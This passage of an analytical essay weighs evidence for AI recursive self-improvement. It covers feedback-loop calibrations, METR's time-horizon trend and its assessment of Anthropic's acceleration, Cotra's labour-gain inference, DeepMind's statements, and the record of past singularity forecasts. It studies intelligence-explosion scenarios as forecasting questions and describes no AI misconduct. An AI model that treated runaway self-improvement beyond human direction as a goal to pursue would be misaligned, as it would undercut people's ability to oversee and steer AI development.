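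In other words, each additional point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Since doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, each doubling must roughly double the research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15%.

The actual figure seems to have been lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that AI was making them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. By this estimate, the loop was a little over half as strong as it needed to be. To reach the threshold, the gain would have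 had to be roughly tenfold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. If the true gain was twofold, the result is only about 4% per point. They also note that research output usually rises by less than human productivity, because human labour is only one input.

However, 9% is an average over the whole period, and they believe the effect has been growing. Suppose the first eight points made engineers only 1.2 times as productive, and the next eight brought the total to four times. The second half then averages about 16% a point, which is above the threshold. With the same first half but a total gain of only twofold, it averages under 7%. So we can't tell from the overall average whether the loop was already strong enough by the end of the period.

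The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list a newer estimate of tenfold a year, which covers more of the development process. With that figure and nothing else changed, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% they estimate. But research resources may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in resources means a lower return to research, and so a higher threshold. The calibration is best read as showing that the loop is within a factor of two or three of the threshold, either above or below it.

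Other evidence is mixed too. When researchers asked AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found improvements cheaply at first. But their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, much sooner than human researchers' progress did. There is also evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. If better algorithms need ever larger runs to be useful, progress will stall once computing power stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers looked for algorithms that suit large runs because computing power was growing, and that they might have looked for different ones if it had been fixed.

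In practice, computing power probably won't stay fixed. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. This economic loop adds to the one through algorithms. If the algorithm loop contributes about 0.56 of the required 1, as the 9% figure implies, the economic loop would have to supply the remaining 0.44. The economic loop is slower because data centres take time to build, and local opposition or regulation can block it. Still, evidence that algorithms alone can't sustain an acceleration doesn't rule out that the two loops together could.

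The most useful missing number is the effect of AI capabilities on research effort. Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence of this effect, and they suggest experiments that randomly give research teams more or less capable AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR has since found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as before. Measuring overall speed is not a substitute for measuring the effect on research effort, because a doubling could be a one-time gain or part of a continuing acceleration.

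## Revising the estimate as early steps come true

Estimates of the chance of a singularity made in 2010 or 2021 relied on guesses at every step. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, and at least one laboratory seemed to be improving its models about twice as fast as before. How much should these developments raise our confidence in the whole chain?

### What a confirmed step is worth

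If a chain has three steps, each with a probability of 0.5 given the ones before it, the whole chain has a probability of 0.5³, or 0.125. When the first step happens, its probability becomes 1. If the other two probabilities stay the same, the chain's probability rises to 0.25.

Confirming the first step divides the probability of the whole chain by the probability assigned to that step. The total doubles if the step had a 0.5 chance, grows tenfold if it had a 0.1 chance, and grows by only about 5% if it had a 0.95 chance. The same news should therefore change people's estimates by different amounts. When AI learns to program, an advocate who always thought this obvious should raise their estimate only slightly, while a sceptic who called it very unlikely should raise theirs by a large factor.

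The figures for the second and third steps were already conditional on the first, so its success alone is no reason to raise them. People often want to raise them anyway, usually because they wrote down unconditional figures and forgot that the steps share causes. Suppose each step is either easy, with a 0.8 chance of success, or hard, with a 0.2 chance, and that easy and hard are equally likely. Each step still has an overall probability of 0.5. The total then depends on whether one cause decides the difficulty of several steps at once:

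| How the steps are connected | At the start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is easy or hard independently | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| One cause decides steps 1 and 2 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| One cause decides all three | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

The first success doubles the total in every row. Someone who started at 0.125 and noticed only afterwards that all three steps depend on one cause would jump to 0.52, about four times the original estimate. One doubling comes from the success, and the other comes from correcting the earlier failure to account for the shared cause.

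The middle row is the one to worry about in arguments for a singularity. Two steps have come true, but the last step still has the even chance it had at the start. Rosa's train and bus may both run on time because the weather is good, but that doesn't help her family predict whether the police will close the road early.

An early success can even make a later step less likely. In the earlier investment-boom example, the arrival of human-level AI raises the probability that there was a boom from 0.5 to 0.75. The probability that alarmed governments let the work continue therefore falls from 0.6 to 0.45. The probability of the whole chain still rises, from 0.27 to 0.45, because confirming a necessary step can never lower it.

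In practice, people learn when a step happened as well as that it happened. If the chain has a deadline of 2100, human-level AI in 2030 leaves far more time for the remaining steps than human-level AI in 2095, so an early arrival is a good reason to raise the probabilities of those steps. Evidence also rarely confirms a step outright. More often, someone publishes a measurement with a wide margin of error, and the step's probability moves only part of the way to 1.

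### Task length as a measure of ability

Thorstad asked for a measure of ability that grows exponentially. The best answer so far is METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by how long they take humans. METR estimates that the horizon at a 50% success rate rose from two seconds for the language model GPT-2 in 2019 to 14 and a half hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, nearly 15 doublings in seven years.

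The doublings have also come faster. METR's older estimate was one every seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's first update of 2026, put the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It also predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

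A change in the doubling time matters more to the case for a singularity than exponential growth itself, but a single shortening could come from either a feedback loop or a one-time gain from a new training method.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, pointed out that METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exactly known. Allowing for the uncertainty in those times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time could also be wrong because of a bias that remains untested. If more skilled people did the harder tasks, their times understate how long those tasks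 would take the people who did the easy ones.

Measuring the horizon at a 50% success rate also makes the systems look more capable than a stricter threshold would. At 80%, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was just over an hour, about a fourteenth of its horizon at 50%.

A more serious limit is that progress varies with the kind of task. In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did less well on these, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's researchers judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a computer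 can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes months to appear.

So the time horizon meets Thorstad's request only for ability at tasks with clear answers, which is mainly where it has grown exponentially. An argument that needs machines with good research judgement can't simply assume that the same trend holds for that judgement.

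### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The time horizon measures how fast AI is improving but doesn't explain why. To find out whether AI itself was responsible, METR sent a small team to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees, spent eleven weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work, although companies give it free use of their models.

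METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR's overall judgement was "around twice" for well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anyone who prefers the first explanation has reason to be very skeptical of the 1.9 figure.

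METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably influenced its start in late 2025. On that guess, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. The same calculation using the estimate for all developers gives about 1.3 times.

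Even so, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" there.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions make it hardest to check what caused the speed-up, because they cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with it, and the chain depends on that claim.

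The calculation therefore depends partly on how far to trust METR's judgement. METR disclosed the redactions and the fact that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period (a colleague reviewed that person's work). But METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

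Anthropic's numbers were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR agreed in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

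The shape of the curve is also disputed. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone would fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the same pace before and after. The unreleased models in METR's graph don't fit that pattern. But dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data quite well. A bigger model can produce a one-time jump, whereas a feedback loop should keep steepening the slope, so this reading supports the chain less than a pure change of pace would.

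People reacted to the assessment very differently, partly because a confirmed step changes an estimate more when it was less expected. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Someone who expected that had to revise their estimate a lot. Mowshowitz had expected roughly what METR found and made only minor changes to his.

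### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) drew a much more dramatic conclusion from METR's figure. She argued that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers about ten times as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The inference is itself a short chain of steps. Progress comes from more computing power for training and from better algorithms. Computing power has not grown any faster than before, so better algorithms must account for the whole speed-up. If algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress, they must now improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double (½ × 3 + ½ = 2). If they supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about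 the speed-up and AI's share in it.

Discovering algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, using a standard economic formula (Cobb–Douglas) in which output is proportional to the square root of each. If computing power stays fixed, tripling output takes nine times as much labour, so the range of two to three for output becomes a range of four to nine for labour.

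Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the gain needed is perhaps tenfold, meaning that each researcher does everything, including reading and thinking, at ten times the normal speed. A team ten times as large would not be equivalent, because its members would get in each other's way.

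Cotra calls the result very uncertain, and anyone can see how uncertain by changing the assumptions. Let *g* be the overall speed-up, *a* the share of the extra speed that comes from AI, *s* the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms, and *e* the exponent on labour, which is 0.5 for a square root. Then, before any allowance for harder ideas,

gain in labour = (1 + *a*(*g* − 1)/*s*)^(1/*e*)

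| Overall speed-up | Share due to AI | Algorithms' share | Exponent | Gain in labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 100% | 1/2 | 0.5 | 21 |
| 2 | 100% | 1/2 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 2 | 100% | 2/3 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1/2 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1/2 | 0.55 | 5.1 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1/2 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 2/3 | 0.55 | 2.0 |

Every row uses figures that METR or its staff consider possible, or that follow from Cotra's own range, yet the answers differ by a factor of ten. The choice between 1.4 and 1.9 matters more than the exponent. Kwa (2026), writing for METR before the assessment, used the exponent 0.55 without the step about algorithms and found that doubling progress needed only 3.5 times the labour.

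The inference also works backwards from an effect to the cause needed to produce it. It would be more convincing if somebody had measured the gain in labour separately. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which fits the inference surprisingly well. But people are bad at judging such gains. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

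When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Those who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the results may have understated the benefit. In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work and a threefold gain in speed. Speed can rise more than value when the extra work programmers produce is less important.

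Kwa avoided self-reports by starting from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and AI helps with nothing else, the same kind of formula gives a gain of √8, or about 2.8. But AI may write longer code to do the same job. Dividing by a rough estimate of the extra length, and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code, lowers the gain to about 2. Kwa settled on roughly 2.5 for the spring of 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also called a true fourfold gain very unlikely that spring.

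A rise from 2.5 in the spring to 10 in October is possible, since the models improved and Kwa left out any help with work other than coding. But a gain of three to six would fit both lines of evidence better, and the middle rows of the table show that METR's findings don't require a larger one. Cotra also suggests that compounding could naively lead to superintelligence within a year, but this assumes that the gain keeps growing as the models improve, which one year's acceleration can't establish.

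### Google DeepMind's two statements

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

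This case matches the middle row of the first table. AI had taken over most of the typing, which a sceptic might once have doubted, but the next step had not followed. The case also casts some doubt on METR's guess about the cause at Anthropic, because a competitor with similar tools had not accelerated. It doesn't refute that guess, since Anthropic may use AI better or for different parts of the work. It also doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, which would need to start at only one company.

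Within weeks, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more like Anthropic. In a November 29 interview, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The company had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Faisal (2026) noted in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs by itself.

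Both statements may be true. AI can be a major factor in progress that isn't speeding up, if ideas are getting harder to find and the laboratory needs AI's help just to keep its old pace. Four releases in five weeks are weak evidence of faster progress, since the models offered different trade-offs between speed and depth. The October report deserves more weight on whether DeepMind has accelerated until the company publishes new measurements, because Kavukcuoglu gave none to support the remark.

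### Is the loop strong enough?

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam made the sceptic's case six weeks before METR's assessment, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). He accepted that AI already helps to improve itself and expected it to progress faster than nearly any other technology. But he estimated that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argued that the existing pace takes exponentially growing resources, that better AI may be needed just to maintain that pace, and that there were no signs of acceleration. He admitted that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

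His point about acceleration now looks wrong, at least for Anthropic. His main claim may still hold, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress. Suppose every 1% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further *k*% improvement, which produces another *k*²%, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total improvement is 1/(1 − *k*) per cent, and the steady pace of progress rises by the same factor. Progress is 1.25 times as fast when *k* is 0.2, a fifth of the strength needed for a runaway loop, and 1.11 times as fast when *k* is 0.1.

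METR's figures suggest that the loop is stronger than Naam thought, but that *k* is still well short of 1, which roughly agrees with the calibration in the previous section. If AI has raised the pace by a factor of 1.7, *k* is about 0.4, and if the factor is 1.3, *k* is a little under 0.25. This calculation is crude because it assumes that the pace has settled. The loop is stronger than these figures imply if the pace is still rising, and weaker if Anthropic's speedup is temporary.

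The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, answered other objections in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One reader, who uses AI at work all day, saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel largely agreed about the present, and said that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But he thinks AI could get very good at AI research while remaining poor at ordinary jobs, because computers can check many of the results, as they can in mathematics. Better research would then produce models that are better at everything. He said that GPT-6 can't edit his videos but does nearly everything far better than GPT-3, and that automated research might produce that much progress in a single year.

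Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that this skips the hard part, which is turning a vague goal into a score that a model can't cheat and finding data to match. Patel offered several scores that don't depend on any particular method, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also pointed out that past breakthroughs have spread. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also worked for images. A study he commissioned compared public training sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. Most of the improvement came from filtering and from synthetic text. Machine learning researchers had done that work without expertise in other fields, so Patel sees no reason why AI couldn't do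 it.

These are good replies to the claim that narrow progress must stay narrow, but they rely on breakthroughs that people chose and directed. In METR's November tests, the models failed completely at designing a useful test of AI, which is very close to the task Wu called the hard part. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, also questions the step from automated AI research to general superintelligence, noting that the industry has narrowed its efforts to coding and AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Patel could still be right if the models' judgement improves over the next few generations, as their programming did.

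### Where the chain stands

Some steps no longer need an argument. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of approximate solutions, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed that month in *The Mathocalypse*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI followed in November. AI can plainly do original research of the highest quality when a computer can check the result. Here is the whole chain for machine learning as it stood in early December 2026:

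| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies | Established |
| AI equals or surpasses the best experts in some research | Established for mathematics |
| AI makes AI progress faster | Partly measured at Anthropic; Google DeepMind found no significant effect in October |
| AI has good research judgement | Partly measured, with poor results so far |
| AI does AI research without people | Has not happened |
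| Progress keeps accelerating without more people or computing power | Untested |
| The gains extend to virtually all intellectual tasks and reach superintelligence | Untested |

Suppose that Ines made her estimate for 2100 before any of this. She gave human-level AI a probability of 0.8, greater-than-human AI after that 0.9, machines taking over most AI research 0.8, improvements that don't dwindle away 0.7, and nobody stopping them 0.8. Multiplied together, these gave 32%. She now raises each of the first three figures to 0.95, which brings the result to 48%. Even if she were certain of all three, it would reach only 56%. The rest of her doubt is about dwindling returns and human intervention, and the evidence of 2025 and 2026 provides little information about either.

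She may learn more about dwindling returns soon. Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year. Over the next year it should rise by about 29 more if the speed-up was a single change of pace, or by about 42 if the pace doubles again during the year. That 13-point difference should be visible, though METR warns that models are approaching the top scores on many of the benchmarks. Even a 42-point rise would not settle whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration, because Anthropic will also have bought more chips, and she would need to know how much of the gain came from them.

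## Checking against the record of past predictions

So far Ines has judged the argument by estimating how likely each step is. She can also check how similar predictions have turned out. Since the 1950s, people have predicted when machines would think, and many of those dates have passed. Sceptics have also made predictions she can check.

### Dates for thinking machines

In a 1957 lecture, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, made four predictions for the next ten years. They predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. They also predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem, that a computer would write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020)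 quotes the lecture at length.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which was 40 years after the prediction instead of ten. Proving an important new theorem took about as long, if one counts a program's 1996 solution of the Robbins problem, an old question in algebra. AI has since proved far more important results. Whether computers have written music of real aesthetic value depends on which critics one asks. Psychologists mostly did not come to express their theories as computer programs.

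In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. But the lecture gave a deadline, and the chess prediction took four times that long to come true. His assessment is defensible only if the test is whether computers would ever do these things.

People also often quote Simon as predicting in 1965 that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced the sentence to 1960 and found that, in the surrounding text, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involve handling rough physical surroundings or meeting others face to face. So it isn't clear that he was predicting human-level AI in today's sense. The quoted prediction was still wrong as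 written, but what he said about rough surroundings has held up well.

Good revised his dates several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he put the intelligence explosion in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. These dates were 20, 16 and 24 years away when he gave them. A date that stays about 20 years away for a decade probably reflects the forecaster's sense of "fairly soon" more than anything he has measured.

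Vinge was careful to avoid this. *The Coming Technological Singularity* mentions a complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave a fixed window, and would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge also described what people should see if the singularity were not coming, which few forecasters do. Computer hardware would start to improve more slowly in the early 2000s. Computing power kept growing, so that sign didn't appear. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, stood by the window, which has four years left.

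Two predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil are also still open. He expects that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. He predicts the singularity for 2045, when, according to Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, computer intelligence is supposed to exceed that of all humanity a billionfold.

In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky predicted that the singularity would happen in 2021. He later disowned the essay and replaced the forecast with a target of 2005, on the condition that he received $100 million a year. Readers easily mistake such a target for a prediction.

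Molecular nanotechnology, which means building products atom by atom with tiny machines, has a similar history, and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Its best-known advocate, Eric Drexler, told the magazine *Wired* in 1995 that he expected one in 2015. The chemist Richard Smalley, who later became the idea's most prominent critic, said 2000. In 1999 Yudkowsky gave the technology a more than 70% chance of arriving between 2003 and 2015, according to Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of forecasts.

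| Prediction | Made in | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: computer is chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | Happened in 1997 |
| Simon: machines can do any human work | 1960 | 1980 | Failed |
| Good: explosive development in science | 1962 | 1978 | Failed |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 1965 | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
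| Drexler: molecular assembler | 1995 | 2015 | Failed |
| Yudkowsky: singularity | 1996 | 2021 | Withdrawn; did not happen |
| Kurzweil: Turing test | 1999 | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil: singularity | 2005 | 2045 | Open |

### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

One forecast of a singularity came due last month. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a formula in *Science* predicting that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, chosen because it was von Foerster's birthday. The calculation gave late 2026, plus or minus five and a half years.

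The reasoning behind it was serious. Most animal populations grow more slowly as they get crowded, because the animals compete. But people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might develop better technology and grow faster. Von Foerster and his colleagues therefore let the growth rate rise with the population *N*:

d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀*N*^(1 + 1/*k*)

The solution is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date *t*₀:

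*N* = *K* / (*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

They found the values of *t*₀, *K* and *k* that best fitted 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The typical error was only 7%. Since *k* came out at 0.99, the population doubles roughly every time the remaining time halves. Here are the formula's values at the start of each year, next to the approximate actual population:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
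|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For more than 30 years the formula's predictions were very good and, if anything, too low. In 1987 Umpleby published a piece in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

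By then, though, the mechanism had long since failed. The formula requires the growth rate to rise from 1.6% a year in 1965 to 2.7% in 1990. The real rate peaked at just over 2% in the 1960s, around the time the paper came out, and had dropped to about 1.8% by 1990. The population stayed close to the forecast because it had started above the curve and because totals respond slowly to changes in the growth rate. Anyone who checked the doubling time could have seen by the 1980s that the forecast was wrong, even though the population still matched it. Similarly, an AI capability score could stay close to an accelerating curve for some time after the acceleration had stopped.

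The good fit didn't help because the formula had to be extrapolated far beyond the growth in the data. The data covered about five doublings, but the formula needed another six by the start of 2026, then infinitely many in the next ten and a half months. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought the extrapolation was safe because, measured in time, it went only 4% beyond their last observation. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30.

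The fit also couldn't show whether the cause of the growth would last. More people did go on producing better technology, but people who were better off chose to have fewer children, and the formula had no term for that choice. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, suggest a check that would have exposed this gap, which is to ask whether the model would still have worked if history had gone slightly differently in some respect the model leaves out. The hyperbola would have broken down if parents at any time in the past two thousand years had widely preferred two children to five, so the model depends on the unstated assumption that they never would.

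Von Foerster and his coauthors forecast only that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two millennia, and they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) considers the paper tongue-in-cheek and thinks von Foerster expected some such control to take over. According to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026), the birth rate has roughly halved since 1960, though no central mechanism caused this. Most readers remembered the date but forgot the condition, which is the habit Nordmann complained about.

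This history counts against predicting a singularity by fitting a hyperbola to past data and reading off the date. It counts much less against the idea of a feedback loop. Something like von Foerster's loop seems to have operated for centuries, though it eventually broke at a link that nobody had measured. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko repeated the exercise with newer data, found hyperbolic growth from about 1700, and got a date of 2030.

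### When the sceptics were wrong

On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, another physicist, read about it in the next day's *Times*. While walking through London, he realized that if an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction could sustain itself. Nine years later, a reactor in Chicago produced a self-sustaining nuclear reaction.

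Rutherford was right about the method he knew. When physicists fired protons at atoms, most of the protons missed, and the experiment used far more energy than it released. His mistake was to conclude that no other method could work. Still, Szilard's idea was only a bare possibility. He didn't know of a suitable element, and the ones he thought of first didn't work. Nobody discovered that uranium splits until the end of 1938. In 1933, it would have been reasonable to give atomic power a 5% chance within ten years, but Rutherford ruled out even that when he called it "moonshine".

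Dreyfus has a better record. In 1965 he argued that Simon's ten-year predictions would fail, and they did. He later described a "first-step fallacy", in which researchers take an early success as a sign that they are close to the goal, like someone who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. This is a good objection to any chained argument that treats success at the first step as evidence for the later ones. But he also made fun of the chess programs of the day, and within two years he lost to one. He protested that he had never said computers couldn't play chess, only that they couldn't yet play it well.

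Dreyfus's deeper argument was that people rely on know-how that nobody can write down as rules. That may be true, and it explains why hand-written programs were disappointing for so long. It doesn't apply in the same way to systems that learn from examples, since nobody has to write down the rules for them. Like Rutherford, Dreyfus was mostly right about the existing method but drew too broad a conclusion. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive in the 1960s.

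The most precise example of forecasters underestimating AI progress comes from a 2022 tournament on long-term risks, held by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its participants included subject experts and superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would achieve a gold-medal score by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems.

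Yudkowsky did better. In a public disagreement with the AI researcher Paul Christiano in 2021, he put the probability at more than 16%. Longterm Wiki marks this as correct, which is too generous, since a person who says 16% still expects the event not to happen. It is fairer to compare his estimate with the others. His was about seven times the superforecasters' estimate, and the experts' was nearly four times the superforecasters'. Because this is only one question, the result is a moderate reason to trust the superforecasters less about AI, and little evidence about how well they forecast elections or wars.

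Cautious predictions about mathematics have been wrong more than once. Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate how hard it is to predict an insight, and suggested that its age hinted that a proof probably wasn't close. The proof came 14 years later, with AI.

### Kokotajlo's scenario of 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of where AI was heading. It is worth checking because it made many small predictions instead of one large one.

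Several of the predictions came true. *AI 2027*, his later scenario, lists as successes models that reason in steps before answering, the use of more computing power on each answer, sweeping export controls on chips, and training runs that cost $100 million. The earlier scenario also described a wave of excitement about chatbots. Some of its predictions were too slow. It had AI matching expert players of Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's system Cicero was playing at a high level by late 2022. Others were too dramatic, such as the prediction that AI propaganda and censorship would divide the internet into separate ideological territories.

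Kokotajlo's own group chose that list of successes, so a reader should discount it a little. Even so, the record is impressive for a five-year forecast in a fast-moving field, and it gives some reason to take his later forecasts seriously. It gives less reason to trust them about an intelligence explosion. The story stopped at 2026, before the steps in which machines take over research, so its successes don't show how well he can predict those steps. Forecasting that companies will build bigger chatbots is also a different skill from forecasting whether a feedback loop will sustain itself.

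### Studies of many predictions

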